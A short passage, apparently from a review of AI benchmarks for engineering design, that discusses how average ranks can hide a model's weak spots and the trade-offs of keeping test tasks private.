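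An overall average can hide a weakness. In Chi and colleagues' main comparison of nine models, GPT-5.4 had the best average rank over the 47 tasks but came last on all three structural tasks. Someone choosing a model to design trusses would do better to look only at the structural results.

Keeping test cases private slows this process. Han and colleagues plan to release 29 of their 85 tasks and hold back the rest for a competition. But outsiders then can't inspect most of the tests for mistakes, and a laboratory that submits many versions still learns a little about the hidden tasks from each score. Introducing new test loads from time to time would limit that learning but make older and newer results harder to compare.
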